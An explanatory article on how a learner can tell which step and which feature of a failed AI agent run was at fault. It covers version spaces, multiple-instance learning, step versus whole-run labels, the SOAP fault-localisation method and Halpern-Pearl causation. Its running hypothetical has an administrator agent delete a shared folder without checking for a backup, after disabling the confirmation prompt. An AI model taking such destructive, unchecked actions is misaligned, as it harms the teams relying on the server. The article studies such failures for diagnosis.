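# Which feature makes a negative example forbidden: assigning the fault in a bad demonstration

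## What a bad example leaves undecided

In machine learning, a **negative example** is a case that a teacher gives a learner to show what not to do. The learner may be a person or a program, and the case may be a wrong answer, a badly built tower of blocks or a failed attempt at a long task. The learner should infer a prohibition, which is a rule that excludes the bad example and others like it but allows acceptable conduct. The example alone does not determine that rule, because it usually differs from an acceptable one in many features, and the label "bad" is consistent with prohibiting any of them. A learner that blames a feature that did no harm commits a **misattribution**. It will avoid that feature and may well repeat the actual mistake.

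The difficulty is acute for AI agents, language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. A **run** is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task (many papers say "trajectory"), and a **step** is one action with the observation that follows it. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run may have dozens or even hundreds of steps, while a single early decision introduces the error that makes the task fail. Each step has many **features**, meaning properties that a rule could mention, including omissions such as failing to check something. A **hypothesis** is any rule the learner can consider, and a great many hypotheses fit a single failed run.

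### Credit assignment

In 1961 Marvin Minsky named the underlying difficulty the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out how much each decision contributed to a result. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but that result depends on a vast number of decisions. Allen Newell had already doubted that a single result for a whole game provides enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available, and Minsky agreed. He thought that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines built that way are weak problem solvers.

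Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a generated program succeeded, the system reinforced its individual instructions. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky argued that a working program succeeds because groups of its instructions act together, so reinforcing instructions individually misassigns the credit.

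"Credit" here includes blame, which is harder to assign. A successful run at least demonstrates one way of doing the task, but a negative training signal indicates only that an attempt was poor, not what to change, as *InT* (2026) points out for language models that reason step by step. A learner also can't assume that the error came early, because in the failed attempts that *InT* examined, more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against each other, gives every step of a run the same credit, as *My FAULT* (2026) notes. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models.

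### A deleted folder

For example, an agent with administrator rights must free disk space on a server that several teams share. In a 12-step run, it misreads an outdated listing at step 3 and concludes that nobody uses a certain folder. At step 7 it deletes the whole folder without checking for a backup. It gets the first error message at step 9, when a program that needed the folder fails. In a second run on the same task, which ends well, the agent works from a current listing, confirms that a backup exists and removes old log files one at a time.

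In both runs, the agent holds administrator rights and other teams use the server. These are the two **shared features**. The bad run also has twelve **differing features**, which the acceptable run lacks.

| Step | Differing features of the bad run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ranks folders by size alone | 1 |
| 3 | relies on an outdated listing; takes a folder in use for an abandoned one | 2 |
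| 5 | opens none of the files in the folder | 1 |
| 6 | plans the clean-up as a single command | 1 |
| 7 | deletes a whole folder; deletes without checking for a backup; turns off the confirmation prompt | 3 |
| 9 | meets an error message | 1 |
| 10 | restarts the failed program | 1 |
| 11 | reads that program's log | 1 |
| 12 | reports an unresolved error | 1 |

Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form "forbidden when all these features are present". To forbid the bad run, a rule may list only features that the bad run has. There are 14 of those, and each can be listed or left out, so 2^14 = 16,384 rules qualify. To permit the acceptable run, the rule must also list at least one feature that the acceptable run lacks. This excludes the 2^2 = 4 rules built from shared features alone: administrator rights, a shared server, both together, and the empty list, which forbids everything.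 The remaining 16,380 rules all fit both runs, including "never restart a failed program" and "never read a log while holding administrator rights".

Now suppose somebody marks step 7 as faulty. If the mark means that the whole difference between the good run and the bad one lies in that step, the rule must include at least one of the step's three differing features and no differing features from other steps. Three features give 2^3 - 1 = 7 non-empty combinations. Each can stand alone or be combined with one or both of the shared features, which makes 7 x 4 = 28 rules. If the person also names the missing backup check as the reason, only one differing feature remains and the count falls to 4. The rule may forbid deleting without a backup check everywhere, only for agents with administrator rights, only on shared servers, or only for agents with administrator rights on shared servers.

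Both reductions rest on a strict reading of what the person meant. Someone who marks step 7 may mean merely that something there played a part. On that reading the rule must mention a feature of step 7 but may mention features of other steps as well, and 7 x 2^9 x 4 = 14,336 rules survive. The mark has then achieved almost nothing. A small count is no proof of success either. Marking step 9, where the trouble became visible, leaves only 4 rules, and every one of them forbids meeting an error message. Marking step 3 leaves 12, none of which mentions a backup. (Whether step 3 or step 7 deserves the mark depends on what "fault" means, which is a dispute of its own.)

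So the learner faces three separate questions: which step was at fault, which feature of that step made it bad, and how widely the resulting prohibition applies. In this example, the answers divide the 16,380 rules by 585, then by 7, then by 4, leaving one. The first factor is large because of how the features happen to be spread over the run. If all twelve had belonged to step 7, marking that step as the fault would have ruled nothing out.

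A learner can identify the faulty step but blame the wrong feature of it. It might then stop deleting whole folders but keep deleting single files that have no backup. Even if it identifies the right feature, it can draw the wrong rule from it. If the rule is too broad, the learner might demand a backup check before clearing its own temporary files. If the rule is too narrow, it will skip the check on any machine where it lacks administrator rights.

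### What the counts take for granted

The figure of 16,380 depends on the learner's list of features. If the learner doesn't record omitted actions, the list loses the missing backup check and the unopened files of step 5. That leaves 2^12 - 2^2 = 4,092 rules, about a quarter as many, but the learner is worse off because the correct rule is not among them.

The permitted form of the rules matters even more. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook treatment, points out that allowing only conjunctions (rules whose conditions must all hold) is already a bias strong enough to let a learner predict cases it has never seen. Without such a restriction, the learner cannot use the examples to predict unseen cases. Fourteen features can occur in 16,384 combinations, and an unrestricted rule may forbid or permit each combination independently. That makes 2^16,384 possible rules, and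 the two runs eliminate three quarters of them. For any combination the learner has not seen, exactly half of the remaining rules forbid it and half permit it.

A learner can also keep every rule available but treat some as more plausible than others. The textbook's example is a decision tree, which can represent any such rule, though the learning procedure prefers small trees. In the case of the deleted folder, if each additional feature halves a rule's plausibility, the plain rule against deleting without a backup check starts with a probability of about 1 in 580 instead of 1 in 16,380. But so do the eleven other one-feature rules, including the one against reading logs. The learner could tell them apart only by knowing about servers, backups and logs. A language model has a good deal of such knowledge before it sees any example, so it may guess the right prohibition from a single run,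 but the same knowledge will mislead it when the real reason is unusual.

### The near miss

A teacher who controls the examples can more simply choose a bad example that differs from an acceptable one in a single respect. The idea comes from Winston's (1970) doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston's program learned to describe simple structures such as an arch, in which two upright blocks stand apart and support a third. If the uprights are pushed together until they touch, the structure is no longer an arch. Since nothing else has changed, the program can add to its description that the uprights must not touch.

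Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains why the program needed such careful teaching. It could easily learn from positive examples, however varied, by loosening its description just enough to cover each new one. Negative examples raised two problems. Several features might account for the "miss", and even when the program had identified the right feature, it could tighten its description in more than one way, because its concepts formed a tree running from the specific to the general. (In the server case, "folder" might stand for folders, for stored data or for anything an agent cannot recreate.) Winston therefore used only **near misses** as negative examples, which Porter defines strictly as differing from the current concept in one feature. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* uses the term more loosely, for a negative example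 that closely resembles a positive one, and describes a program that finds its own near misses by analogy. Under this looser definition, a near miss can differ in two features, and the fault may then lie in either or in the combination.

A near miss for the deleted folder would be a pair of runs that match in everything except the backup check. In the acceptable run, the agent confirms that a backup exists, deletes the folder and causes the same error, and the folder's owner restores the data a few minutes later. Only one feature now differs and the other 13 are shared, so the count is 2^14 - 2^13 = 8,192 rules. All of these rules include the missing backup check, and they differ only in which of the other 13 features must also be present before the prohibition applies. The near miss therefore settles which feature to blame but leaves the scope of the prohibition more open than before.

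Near misses are also much harder to get in runs than in blocks. Moving one block leaves the others in place, but an agent that checks for a backup and finds none will probably not delete the folder, so it will meet no error, restart nothing and write a different report, and most of the twelve differences will return. Even listing the differences requires deciding which steps of the two runs correspond. Porter remarks that Winston set the equivalent problem aside by expecting the teacher to present examples that differ little.

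### Keeping track of the rules that remain

Winston's program held one description at a time and had to go back and choose again when a later example contradicted its choice. Mitchell (1977) proposed in *Version Spaces* keeping every rule that fits the examples so far and dropping those that conflict with new ones, so the learner never has to backtrack. He developed the approach further in 1982. The set of remaining rules is called the **version space**, and the 16,380 rules above are an example.

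As Porter describes the method, the learner doesn't list every rule that fits. It stores only the most specific and the most general ones, since everything between them fits too. When the learner is learning a prohibition, the examples switch their usual roles, because the bad run is an instance of "forbidden" and the acceptable run is a counterexample. The most specific rule for the deleted folder lists all 14 features of the bad run. The 12 most general rules each list one feature that differs between the runs. The learner therefore stores 13 rules instead of 16,380.

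Each new bad run loosens the specific boundary by striking out features that the run lacks, and removes from the general boundary any rule that fails to forbid it. Each new acceptable run tightens the general boundary and removes from the specific boundary any rule that would forbid it. *Concept Learning* analyses a related method with a lower and an upper bound, finds that the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result, and interprets Winston's program as an attempt at the same strategy. In the server case, adding the near miss shrinks the general boundary from twelve rules to one, the plain rule against deleting without a backup check. In a second bad run, an agent with administrator rights on the same shared server deletes a single file without checking for a backup. This run has none of the other eleven differing features, so adding it reduces the specific boundary to three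 features and leaves four rules. These are the same four that remained when a person named the reason, although this time nobody did. The second bad run would have left the same four even without the near miss, because it has only one of the twelve differing features. This result assumes that one rule accounts for both bad runs. The four rules differ in scope, and choosing among them requires evidence from other machines or from agents with fewer rights.

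The method also assumes that every label is correct. *Generalizing Version Spaces* identifies this as the basic limitation of the original technique, which considers only rules strictly consistent with the data. The assumption easily fails for agents, because people often label a run by how it turned out. Suppose an administrator agent deletes a file on the shared server without checking for a backup, and nobody wanted the file. The run ends well, and somebody labels it acceptable. That label eliminates all 4 rules that a careful teacher had reached. A learner that still held the original 16,380 rules would keep 16,376, each of which would forbid skipping the backup check only in combination with some other feature, or not at all.

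## Learning from runs labelled bad as a whole

People who operate agents usually learn that a run failed long before anyone knows why. An automatic test can check whether the server still works, and its result is a **run-level label**, a verdict on the whole run that doesn't identify which step was wrong. A **step-level label** is a verdict on a single step and normally requires an expert to read the run. Run-level labels are easy to collect, so a learner may have many of them and can try to find the faulty steps by comparing runs.

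Researchers call this **multiple-instance learning**. The learner receives bags of items, with one label for each bag. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, but the learner never sees which. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) traces the problem to Dietterich and colleagues (1997), who wanted to predict which drug molecules bind to a particular site. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds but not which shape fits, so the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the items.

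For agents, the bag is a run, the items are its steps, and "positive" means faulty. A good label then clears every step in the run, while a bad label means only that at least one step is at fault. The two labels are therefore worth very different amounts. A single good run is enough to clear a step wherever it recurs, but a bad run proves a step faulty only once something has cleared all the others. (Steps seldom recur word for word, so in practice the learner has to describe them by their features and decide which descriptions count as the same.)

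### Dividing suspicion among the steps

Suppose each step i has a score p_i between 0 for harmless and 1 for faulty. The **maximum rule** gives the run the score of its worst step:

run score = max(p_1, p_2, ..., p_n)

If all scores are exactly 0 or 1, this is the same as "at least one step is faulty". The **noisy-or** treats the scores as independent probabilities and computes the chance that at least one step is faulty:

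P(run is bad) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_n)

If each step in the 12-step run that ended with the deleted folder has a 0.1 probability of being faulty before anyone labels the run, the maximum rule scores the run at 0.1 and the noisy-or scores it at 1 - 0.9^12 = 0.72. During training, the maximum rule also attributes a bad run entirely to the step that already has the highest score. If that step is not the faulty one, training can steadily increase its score anyway, whereas the noisy-or continues to give every step some probability of being faulty.

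A faulty step always makes the run bad under this model, so once the run is labelled bad, Bayes' rule raises each step's probability of being faulty only from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.72 = 0.14. Nearly all of the progress in finding the fault comes from accepted runs. Suppose the learner has accepted runs that contain ten of the twelve steps, since agents in successful runs also meet error messages, restart programs and read logs. Only the misread listing at step 3 and the deletion at step 7 are left, each with a probability of 0.1 / (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.53. The two figures add up to more than 1 because there is a 5% chance that both steps are faulty. One more accepted run, in which the agent misreads a listing but deletes nothing, would clear step 3 and leave step 7 as the only explanation.

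### How much data the labels require

Blum and Kalai (1998) proved that the problem is tractable when the items in a bag are independent. As Sabato and Tishby state the theorem, a program that can efficiently learn a class of rules from single items whose labels contain random errors in one direction can also do so from bags. Picking one step at random from each run and giving it the run's label produces single items of this kind. A faulty step is always labelled "bad". A harmless step is labelled "bad" whenever at least one of the other eleven steps is faulty, which happens with probability 1 - 0.9^11 = 0.69. All the errors fall on harmless steps and occur at a constant rate, so with enough runs a learner can distinguish faulty kinds of step, which are always labelled bad, from harmless kinds, which are labelled bad 69% of the time.

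Agents choose each step in response to the previous ones, so independence is a poor assumption for them. Without it, learning from bags can become computationally very hard. Auer and colleagues (1998) studied rules that set a permitted range for each measured property, the kind Dietterich's group had used for molecules. They showed that an algorithm that learned such rules from arbitrary bags, in time polynomial in the bag size and the number of properties, could also learn any formula built as an "or" of "ands". That is possible only if two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Other kinds of rules may still be easy to learn from bags.

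The amount of data is a separate matter, and here the news is better. Sabato and Tishby measure it by the **VC dimension** of a class of rules, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion. If the rules for single steps have dimension d and runs have at most r steps, the dimension of the resulting rules for runs is at most

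max{16, 2d log2(2er)}

where e is about 2.718. The 16,384 rules of the deleted-folder example have d = 14. If a learner applied such rules to steps, the bound would be about 169 for runs of 12 steps and 262 for runs of 120. Runs ten times as long would thus raise it by only 55%.

The proof is a counting argument. A set of m runs contains at most rm steps, and two rules that agree on all of those steps must also agree on all the runs. The rules therefore cannot label the runs in more ways than they can label the steps, and a standard lemma limits the number of step labellings to (erm/d)^d. Labelling the runs in every possible way requires 2^m labellings, which soon exceeds this limit as m grows. The result does not require the steps to be independent. It also holds for ways of combining step labels other than "at least one", if the learner knows in advance which one is used. For "at least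 one", Sabato and Tishby prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for some classes of rules.

But all of this concerns predicting the labels of runs, which a learner can do perfectly while blaming the wrong step. Sabato and Tishby give a simple counterexample in which every bag contains one positive and one negative item. All the bags are positive, so the learner can't tell from their labels which kind of item is which. In the server example, suppose that every unchecked deletion leads to a particular error message and nothing else does. A rule against the message then predicts the run labels exactly as well as a rule against unchecked deletion, however many runs the learner sees.

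### Are step labels worth their cost?

Early experiments in mathematics favoured step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained grading models on 1 to 200 sampled solutions per problem, then had each model pick the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels beat those trained on whole-solution labels at every quantity of data. Whole-solution labels from a large grading model worked noticeably better than those from a check of the final answer, which accepts faulty solutions that reach the right answer.

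Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any such gap probably comes from the learning algorithms and not from a shortage of information in the labels. In their setting each step earns a reward and the label of a run is the sum. The learner has a set of candidate reward models and chooses the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that requires them. For any policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, the error in its estimated value is at most a constant times

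H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of runs, |R| the number of candidate reward models and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the policy under evaluation visits a pair to how often the policy that produced the data does.

Totals are enough even though an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. Many runs pass through the same state, arriving by different routes and going on to different ends. For the errors to cancel in every combination of route and ending, the error accumulated before that state must be nearly the same on every route, and the error after it must be nearly the same for every ending. The estimated totals therefore stay accurate for other policies too. The estimated reward for each step can still be wrong, because large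 errors of opposite sign can remain within a run. So the theorem guarantees an agent that performs well, but not a correct diagnosis of any particular failure.

The guarantee also assumes that one policy produced all the runs independently, that the true reward model is among the candidates, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most importantly, it assumes that the data cover what the new policy will do. Jia and colleagues point out that this condition is much harder to meet when a language model's state contains the whole preceding text. Two different histories then never lead to the same state, so the data must cover entire runs. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each action in a certain 12-step run, that run becomes 2^12 = 4,096 times as likely. For a run of 50 steps, the factor is about 10^15. Most agents built on language models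 work from such a growing record, so the theorem is of little use for them unless something compresses the history into states that recur.

Even where the assumptions hold, "no more difficult up to polynomial factors" allows a large difference in the number of runs needed. For a fixed error, the bound requires a number of runs proportional to H^3, so lengthening the runs from 12 to 120 steps multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a chain of n steps, learning from outcome labels takes roughly n / ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels. That ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The paper also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 on 20-step chains. A factor of n / ln n is well within what the theorem of Jia and colleagues allows.

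### Wrong steps in good runs

Multiple-instance learning uses good runs to rule out steps as faulty, but real agents often succeed despite mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five language models as correct, neutral or wrong. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps. The runs came from four sets of tasks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (long conversations with users).

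| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful runs | Average length | Wrong steps in failed runs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 2.7 steps | 64.6% | 5.2 steps |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 4.0 steps | 62.6% | 7.8 steps |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 11.5 steps | 31.9% | 9.6 steps |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 12.6 steps | 48.0% | 15.8 steps |

Multiplying the shares of wrong steps by the run lengths gives roughly 0.4 to 1 wrong step per successful run. A learner that assumed every step in a run labelled good was correct would accept all of these wrong steps, and some of them may be the same steps that ruin other runs.

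A more forgiving version of the noisy-or gives each faulty step only some chance q of spoiling the run:

P(run is bad) = 1 - (1 - q p_1)(1 - q p_2)...(1 - q p_n)

With q = 0.5, one good run containing a kind of step lowers the estimated probability that the step is harmful from 0.1 to 0.05, and five good runs lower it to about 0.003. A single good run no longer makes the learner permanently treat a harmful step as harmless, but the learner needs more good runs to identify the harmless steps. It also needs an estimate of q, which it may not be able to get from the run labels alone.

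The figures for failed runs are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues conclude from them that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of a single mistake. But their annotators also marked every later step that depended on an error as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. One early mistake can therefore make most of a run count as wrong. These labels show how far an error spreads, and there may be far fewer separate mistakes than steps marked wrong.

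### Combinations and sums

Sometimes steps are harmful only in combination. Misreading a listing does no damage if the agent only writes a report, and deleting a folder is fine if nobody uses it. If each of these steps appears separately in accepted runs, and the other ten steps of the bad run appear in accepted runs too, the learner clears all twelve. It then has no suspects left, which contradicts the assumption that at least one step is faulty. The learner could treat every pair of steps as an extra item, which adds 66 items for a run of 12 steps and 1,225 for a run of 50. But then it must also describe what makes a pair dangerous, and the two steps must occur together often enough for it to notice. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes compounding errors as common in complex agent tasks, so it allows several steps to count as contributing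 to one failure, even if correcting any one of them would not rescue the run.

A label can also reflect the combined effect of a run's steps. A reviewer may reject a run that was slow or clumsy throughout, although every step was acceptable by itself. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a run as a bag of steps whose label is the sum of their rewards, and lets each reward depend on what happened earlier. In one of its tasks, an agent earns a reward for entering a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. The learner sees the agent's position and the total reward for each run, but not whether the agent has collected the key.

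On this task, a model that scored each step by itself predicted the totals badly, with a mean squared error of 7.76. Models with a memory that carries information from step to step reduced this to between 0.36 and 0.49. The model with the best totals, at 0.36, had an error of 0.010 on the rewards of individual steps, hardly better than the 0.011 of the model without memory. It computed its total from a summary of the whole run and obtained the step rewards only afterwards, by subtraction. Another model had to compute its total during training by adding up its own step rewards, and it received each step directly as input alongside its memory. Its error was slightly higher on totals (0.39) but only 0.001 on steps. Accurate predictions of run labels are therefore weak evidence that a model has assigned fault to the right steps, even when the labels contain enough information to do so. All the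 labels in these experiments came from a program with access to the true rewards, and human reviewers would be less consistent.

### Finding faults with failed runs alone

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, published in October 2026, introduces SOAP, a method that starts from a collection of failed runs without step labels instead of comparing good runs with bad ones. It assumes that most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so a faulty step should look unusual.

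SOAP feeds each run to a language model and averages the model's internal activations over the text of each step, which turns the step into a long list of numbers. It then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in these lists and ranks them by strength. The strongest directions may capture only formatting and style, so SOAP selects a band of neighbouring directions from the top 20. Each step's error score is 1 divided by its average squared projection onto this band, so a step that aligns weakly with the band gets a high score.

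These scores have a systematic bias. After a mistake, the agent works from corrupted information, and the failed commands and retries that follow often look worse than the mistake did. A later step where an earlier fault becomes visible is a **symptom**, and the SOAP paper calls its effect on the scores **downstream contamination**. In one failed run, an agent wrote code to loop over the results of a web search that had returned nothing. The uncorrected score was highest for the next step, which contained only the resulting error message.

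SOAP corrects for this using the language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text when it processes a later one. It adds to each step's score γ times the average score of the later steps that draw on it, weighted by how strongly they do so. Suppose that in the server run the deletion at step 7 scores 4 and the error message at step 9 scores 5. If only step 9 draws on step 7, and the steps that draw on step 9 score 2 on average, then with γ = 0.6 the deletion rises to 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 and the error message to 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2, so the deletion now gets more blame than the error message.

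The researchers tested SOAP on collections of failed runs in which annotators had marked the step that first introduced the error responsible for the failure. The table below gives the percentage of runs in which each method picked exactly that step, with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B processing the runs. The last column shows the results for an ordinary classifier trained on the step labels that SOAP used only for tuning.

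| Failed runs | Average length | Random guess | SOAP without correction | SOAP | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 8.7 steps | 12.1 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 43.9 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 51.6 steps | 5.1 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 20.7 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 20.5 steps | 8.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 29.3 steps | 5.2 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 17.4 |

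On Correct-Error, a larger collection of mostly short runs, SOAP reached 61.8%. It beat most of the judges in the comparison (models that read the record and name the faulty step), although one that used GPT-5 did slightly better on the first row. SOAP also ranks the steps, which may be more useful to somebody debugging a run. Its top five included the marked step in 91% of the algorithm-generated runs, but those have at most ten steps. It did so in 51% of the hand-crafted runs, which are much longer.

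The correction for downstream contamination clearly helped only in the first row. Elsewhere it added one or two points, and results on these small collections typically varied by two to five points between random splits.

SOAP also needs some step labels. The researchers set aside 20% of each collection, with its labels, to choose the band of directions, the layer of the language model, γ and other settings. For the hand-crafted set, that is about a dozen runs. On the Magentic-One runs, an unsuitable setting for how many earlier steps can share the blame reduced accuracy from 23.2% to 15.9%, below the uncorrected score.

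Knowing that the runs failed seems to add something to this accuracy, but not a great deal. When the researchers replaced the directions learned from failed runs with random ones, accuracy on the two Who&When sets fell to 33.3% and 25.3%, which still preserves some 60 to 70% of SOAP's advantage over guessing. Most of that advantage must therefore come from the language model's own representation of the steps, together with the tuning. In another test, the researchers took the directions from a different agent's runs. Failed runs then gave 42.9% accuracy on the algorithm-generated set and successful runs gave 38.1%, while the two did equally well on the hand-crafted set.

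Yeh and colleagues' method, OAT, instead learns from successful runs how an agent's internal representations normally develop, then flags the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. In the SOAP comparison, it found the marked step in 16.7% of the algorithm-generated runs and 10.1% of the hand-crafted ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages OAT, because its developers designed it to return a set of contributing steps and it had learned from runs of a different kind.

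### When whole-run labels are enough

Run-level labels work best when good runs are common. If each step has a 10% chance of being faulty and one fault spoils the run, 28% of 12-step runs are good, but only about one in 194 50-step runs is. A learner would need nearly two thousand of these longer runs to get ten good ones. At a fault rate of 1%, 61% of 50-step runs are good, and ordinary operation soon produces enough of them to rule out most harmless steps as the fault.

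The good runs must also include some in which one suspected step occurs without the other. In the server example, the agent deletes the folder because it has misread the listing, so the two steps will nearly always occur together. Another thousand runs by the same agent may leave both at 0.53. A single accepted run could be enough to determine which step is at fault if it came from a different agent, or from the same agent on tasks that require reading listings without deleting anything.

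Someone who only wants better results on similar tasks may not need to know which step was at fault. Blaming a step that always accompanies the real fault does no harm as long as the two occur together, and a learner can test its predictions on new runs from the same source. The mistake does harm when the agent moves to a server where listings are always current and still deletes folders without a backup. With only one failed run and no others to compare it with, the label leaves each of the twelve steps with a 0.14 probability of being faulty.

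## What makes a step the one at fault

People who use different definitions of fault will mark different steps of the same run. A natural first definition is the **but-for test** from law: an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the server example, if the agent had worked from a current listing at step 3, it would have seen that other teams were using the folder and chosen something else to delete. If it had looked for a backup at step 7 and found none, it would have left the folder alone. Steps 3 and 7 therefore both count as causes. Step 9 does not, because the error message was only a symptom and suppressing it would not have brought the folder back.

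A step that passes the test is a cause of the failure, but it may not be a **fault**, meaning conduct that falls short of a standard the agent should have met. The misreading at step 3 was an honest error if nothing showed the agent that its listing was out of date. If the listing had been current, the agent would have picked a folder that really was abandoned and, with the same habits, deleted it without checking for a backup. Nobody would have complained, but the agent would still have done what the teacher wants to forbid. Correcting step 3 would therefore prevent this failure without correcting the fault.

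### When a second command would have done the same harm

Now suppose the agent has also queued a second command, which runs at step 8 and deletes the folder if it is still there. In the actual run, the folder is already gone, so this command returns a "no such folder" error. If step 7 had not deleted the folder, step 8 would have, so step 7 fails the but-for test even though it caused the deletion. Philosophers call this **preemption**, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Step 3 still passes, since an agent with a current listing would have aimed both commands elsewhere. An annotator who used only the but-for test would therefore blame the honest error at step 3 and not the unchecked deletion at step 7.

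Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles such cases. They describe a situation by variables, with equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. Here R7 is 1 if the agent gives the deletion command at step 7, R8 is 1 if the queued command runs, D8 is 1 if the queued command actually deletes the folder, and L is 1 if the folder is lost:

D8 = R8 × (1 - R7)

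L = max(R7, D8)

In the actual run, R7 = 1, R8 = 1, D8 = 0 and L = 1. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets three conditions for an event, or a combination of events, to be a cause of an outcome:

- **AC1:** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values and the event is changed, the outcome does not occur.
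- **AC3:** The combination is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The deletion at step 7 and the loss both happened, which satisfies AC1. For AC2, we hold D8 at its actual value of 0, because step 8 deleted nothing. Changing R7 to 0 then gives L = 0, and the folder survives. A single event has no smaller part, so AC3 holds and step 7 is a cause. Running the queued command is not a cause, because changing R8 to 0 leaves the folder lost whatever else stays fixed. The two commands together are not a cause either. Changing both would save the folder, but step 7 meets AC1 and AC2 by itself, so the pair fails AC3.

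Halpern illustrates the idea with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. People who call Suzy the cause point out that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and AC2 lets them hold that fact fixed. Earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed other variables to take values they never had, which required further conditions to keep Billy from counting as a cause. Halpern defends the new version by how it handles the standard problem cases. He knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right.

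The result also depends on which variables the model contains. If it leaves out D8 and represents the folder as lost when either command runs, the two commands become interchangeable and neither is a cause by itself. The record of an agent's run includes what the agent observed after each action, so the reply "no such folder" at step 8 is available as evidence. It is harder to decide whether the imagined situation makes sense, because holding D8 at 0 while sparing the folder at step 7 means imagining that a working command finds the folder and fails to delete it.

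### Several faults in one run

**Overdetermination** occurs when two causes act together and each would have been enough alone. If two agents delete the same folder at the same moment, neither deletion passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two deletions together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the loss had required both actions, each would have been a cause in its own right.

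Halpern gives an example in which two companies pollute a river and the verdict depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 is enough, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, A alone is a cause, since B's share makes no difference. Halpern notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause even then, and a teacher would certainly want to forbid what B did.

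Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a **degree of responsibility**:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0. When a candidate wins 6-5, the outcome depends on every vote for the winner, so each has responsibility 1. When the result is 11-0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

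For example, suppose an agent writes a program with three separate errors, each of which makes it crash. The crash depends on any one error only after the other two are corrected, so k = 2 and each error has responsibility 1/3. If the program instead crashes only when all three errors occur together, correcting any one prevents the crash, and each has responsibility 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they don't behave like probabilities. They would also make a poor scale for penalties, because each error in the first program is as bad as it would be alone, and its degree is low only because the agent made two more.

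In the server example with the queued command, step 7 has responsibility 1 if holding D8 at 0 is allowed, because keeping a fact as it was doesn't count as a change. Someone who rejects that situation as unreasonable has to cancel the command at step 8 instead, which counts as one change and lowers step 7's responsibility to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two values for Suzy and leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

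Responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define the **degree of blame** as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but have a degree of blame of 0 if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer might answer that the doctor should have known, and calculate the blame from the beliefs a competent doctor would have held.

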